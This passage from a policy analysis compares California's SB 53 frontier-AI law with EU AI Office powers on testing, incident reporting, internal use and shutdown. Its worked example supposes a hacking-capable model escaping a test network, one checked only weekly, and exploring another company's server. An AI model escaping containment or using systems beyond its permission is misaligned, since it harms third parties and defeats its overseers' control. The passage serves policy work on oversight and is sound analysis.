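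A state could copy much of this. California could let officials request documents without first opening an investigation, test models, designate dangerous ones below the threshold, and set fines as a share of revenue. It could also add a duty to mitigate risk to SB 53. Testing would be the hardest to copy well because California has far fewer staff, with eleven posts for SB 53. The AI Office has well over 100 staff, though many work on other matters.

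Europe also has legal advantages. A developer can challenge an American disclosure rule under the First Amendment, and Congress can cancel a state's powers with one statute. American courts also generally require the state to let a business contest an inspection demand before punishing it for refusing, so surprise inspections would be difficult.

California has an advantage over the EU because it can regulate models that a company uses only in its San Francisco office. Those models may be largely out of the European Commission's reach, since the EU's rules apply mainly to models that a developer places on the European market. CSIS adds that EU legislators never considered requiring a shutdown mechanism, so California would have no EU precedent for emergency powers over internal work. The EU's own powers are only four months old, so it is too early to tell how well they work.

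### One vague promise under each rule

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to a single commitment. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to "apply appropriate safeguards" to models that are good at hacking. The developer tests such a model on a network it believes is closed and checks the logs once a week. The model escapes and looks around another company's server but does no damage.

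A California State Assembly committee analysis summarises the current duty as writing, implementing, complying with and publishing a framework. The developer has arguably done all of this, since it applied safeguards it considered appropriate. The table uses invented wording for the stronger commitments.

| Rule | How the commitment might read | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | "We will apply appropriate safeguards." | Sue, but persuade a judge that weekly checks were not "appropriate", a word the developer never defined |
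| Minimum standard | "We will test these models only on networks that independent testers have failed to escape from, and monitor every run continuously." | Sue over a framework without such terms, even if nothing has gone wrong |
| Wider incident definition | Unchanged | Learn of the escape within 48 hours, and seek a fine if the developer hides it |
| Duty before internal use | "We will test our containment before the model first runs code." | Compare the date of the test with the date of the first run |
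| Agency rules | "We will apply the safeguards in the state's current regulation." | Sue for breach, and add continuous monitoring to the regulation after the escape |
| Lower thresholds | Unchanged | Hold developers of smaller models to the same duties |
| Power to halt | Unchanged | Stop the tests, if officials can show an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| EU powers | The developer must reduce serious risks whatever it has promised | Demand records, test the model and require better safeguards, if the model is on the European market |

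The duty to test before internal use would be the easiest to enforce, because a prosecutor could prove a breach by comparing the date of the test with the date internal use began. If it were the only rule, though, a developer could satisfy it with a useless test. The minimum standard addresses this by setting what the test must show, but the prosecutor then needs an expert to explain why the developer's test fell short. A legislature that wanted the laws to prevent harm directly would therefore do best to adopt both rules and fund the expert.
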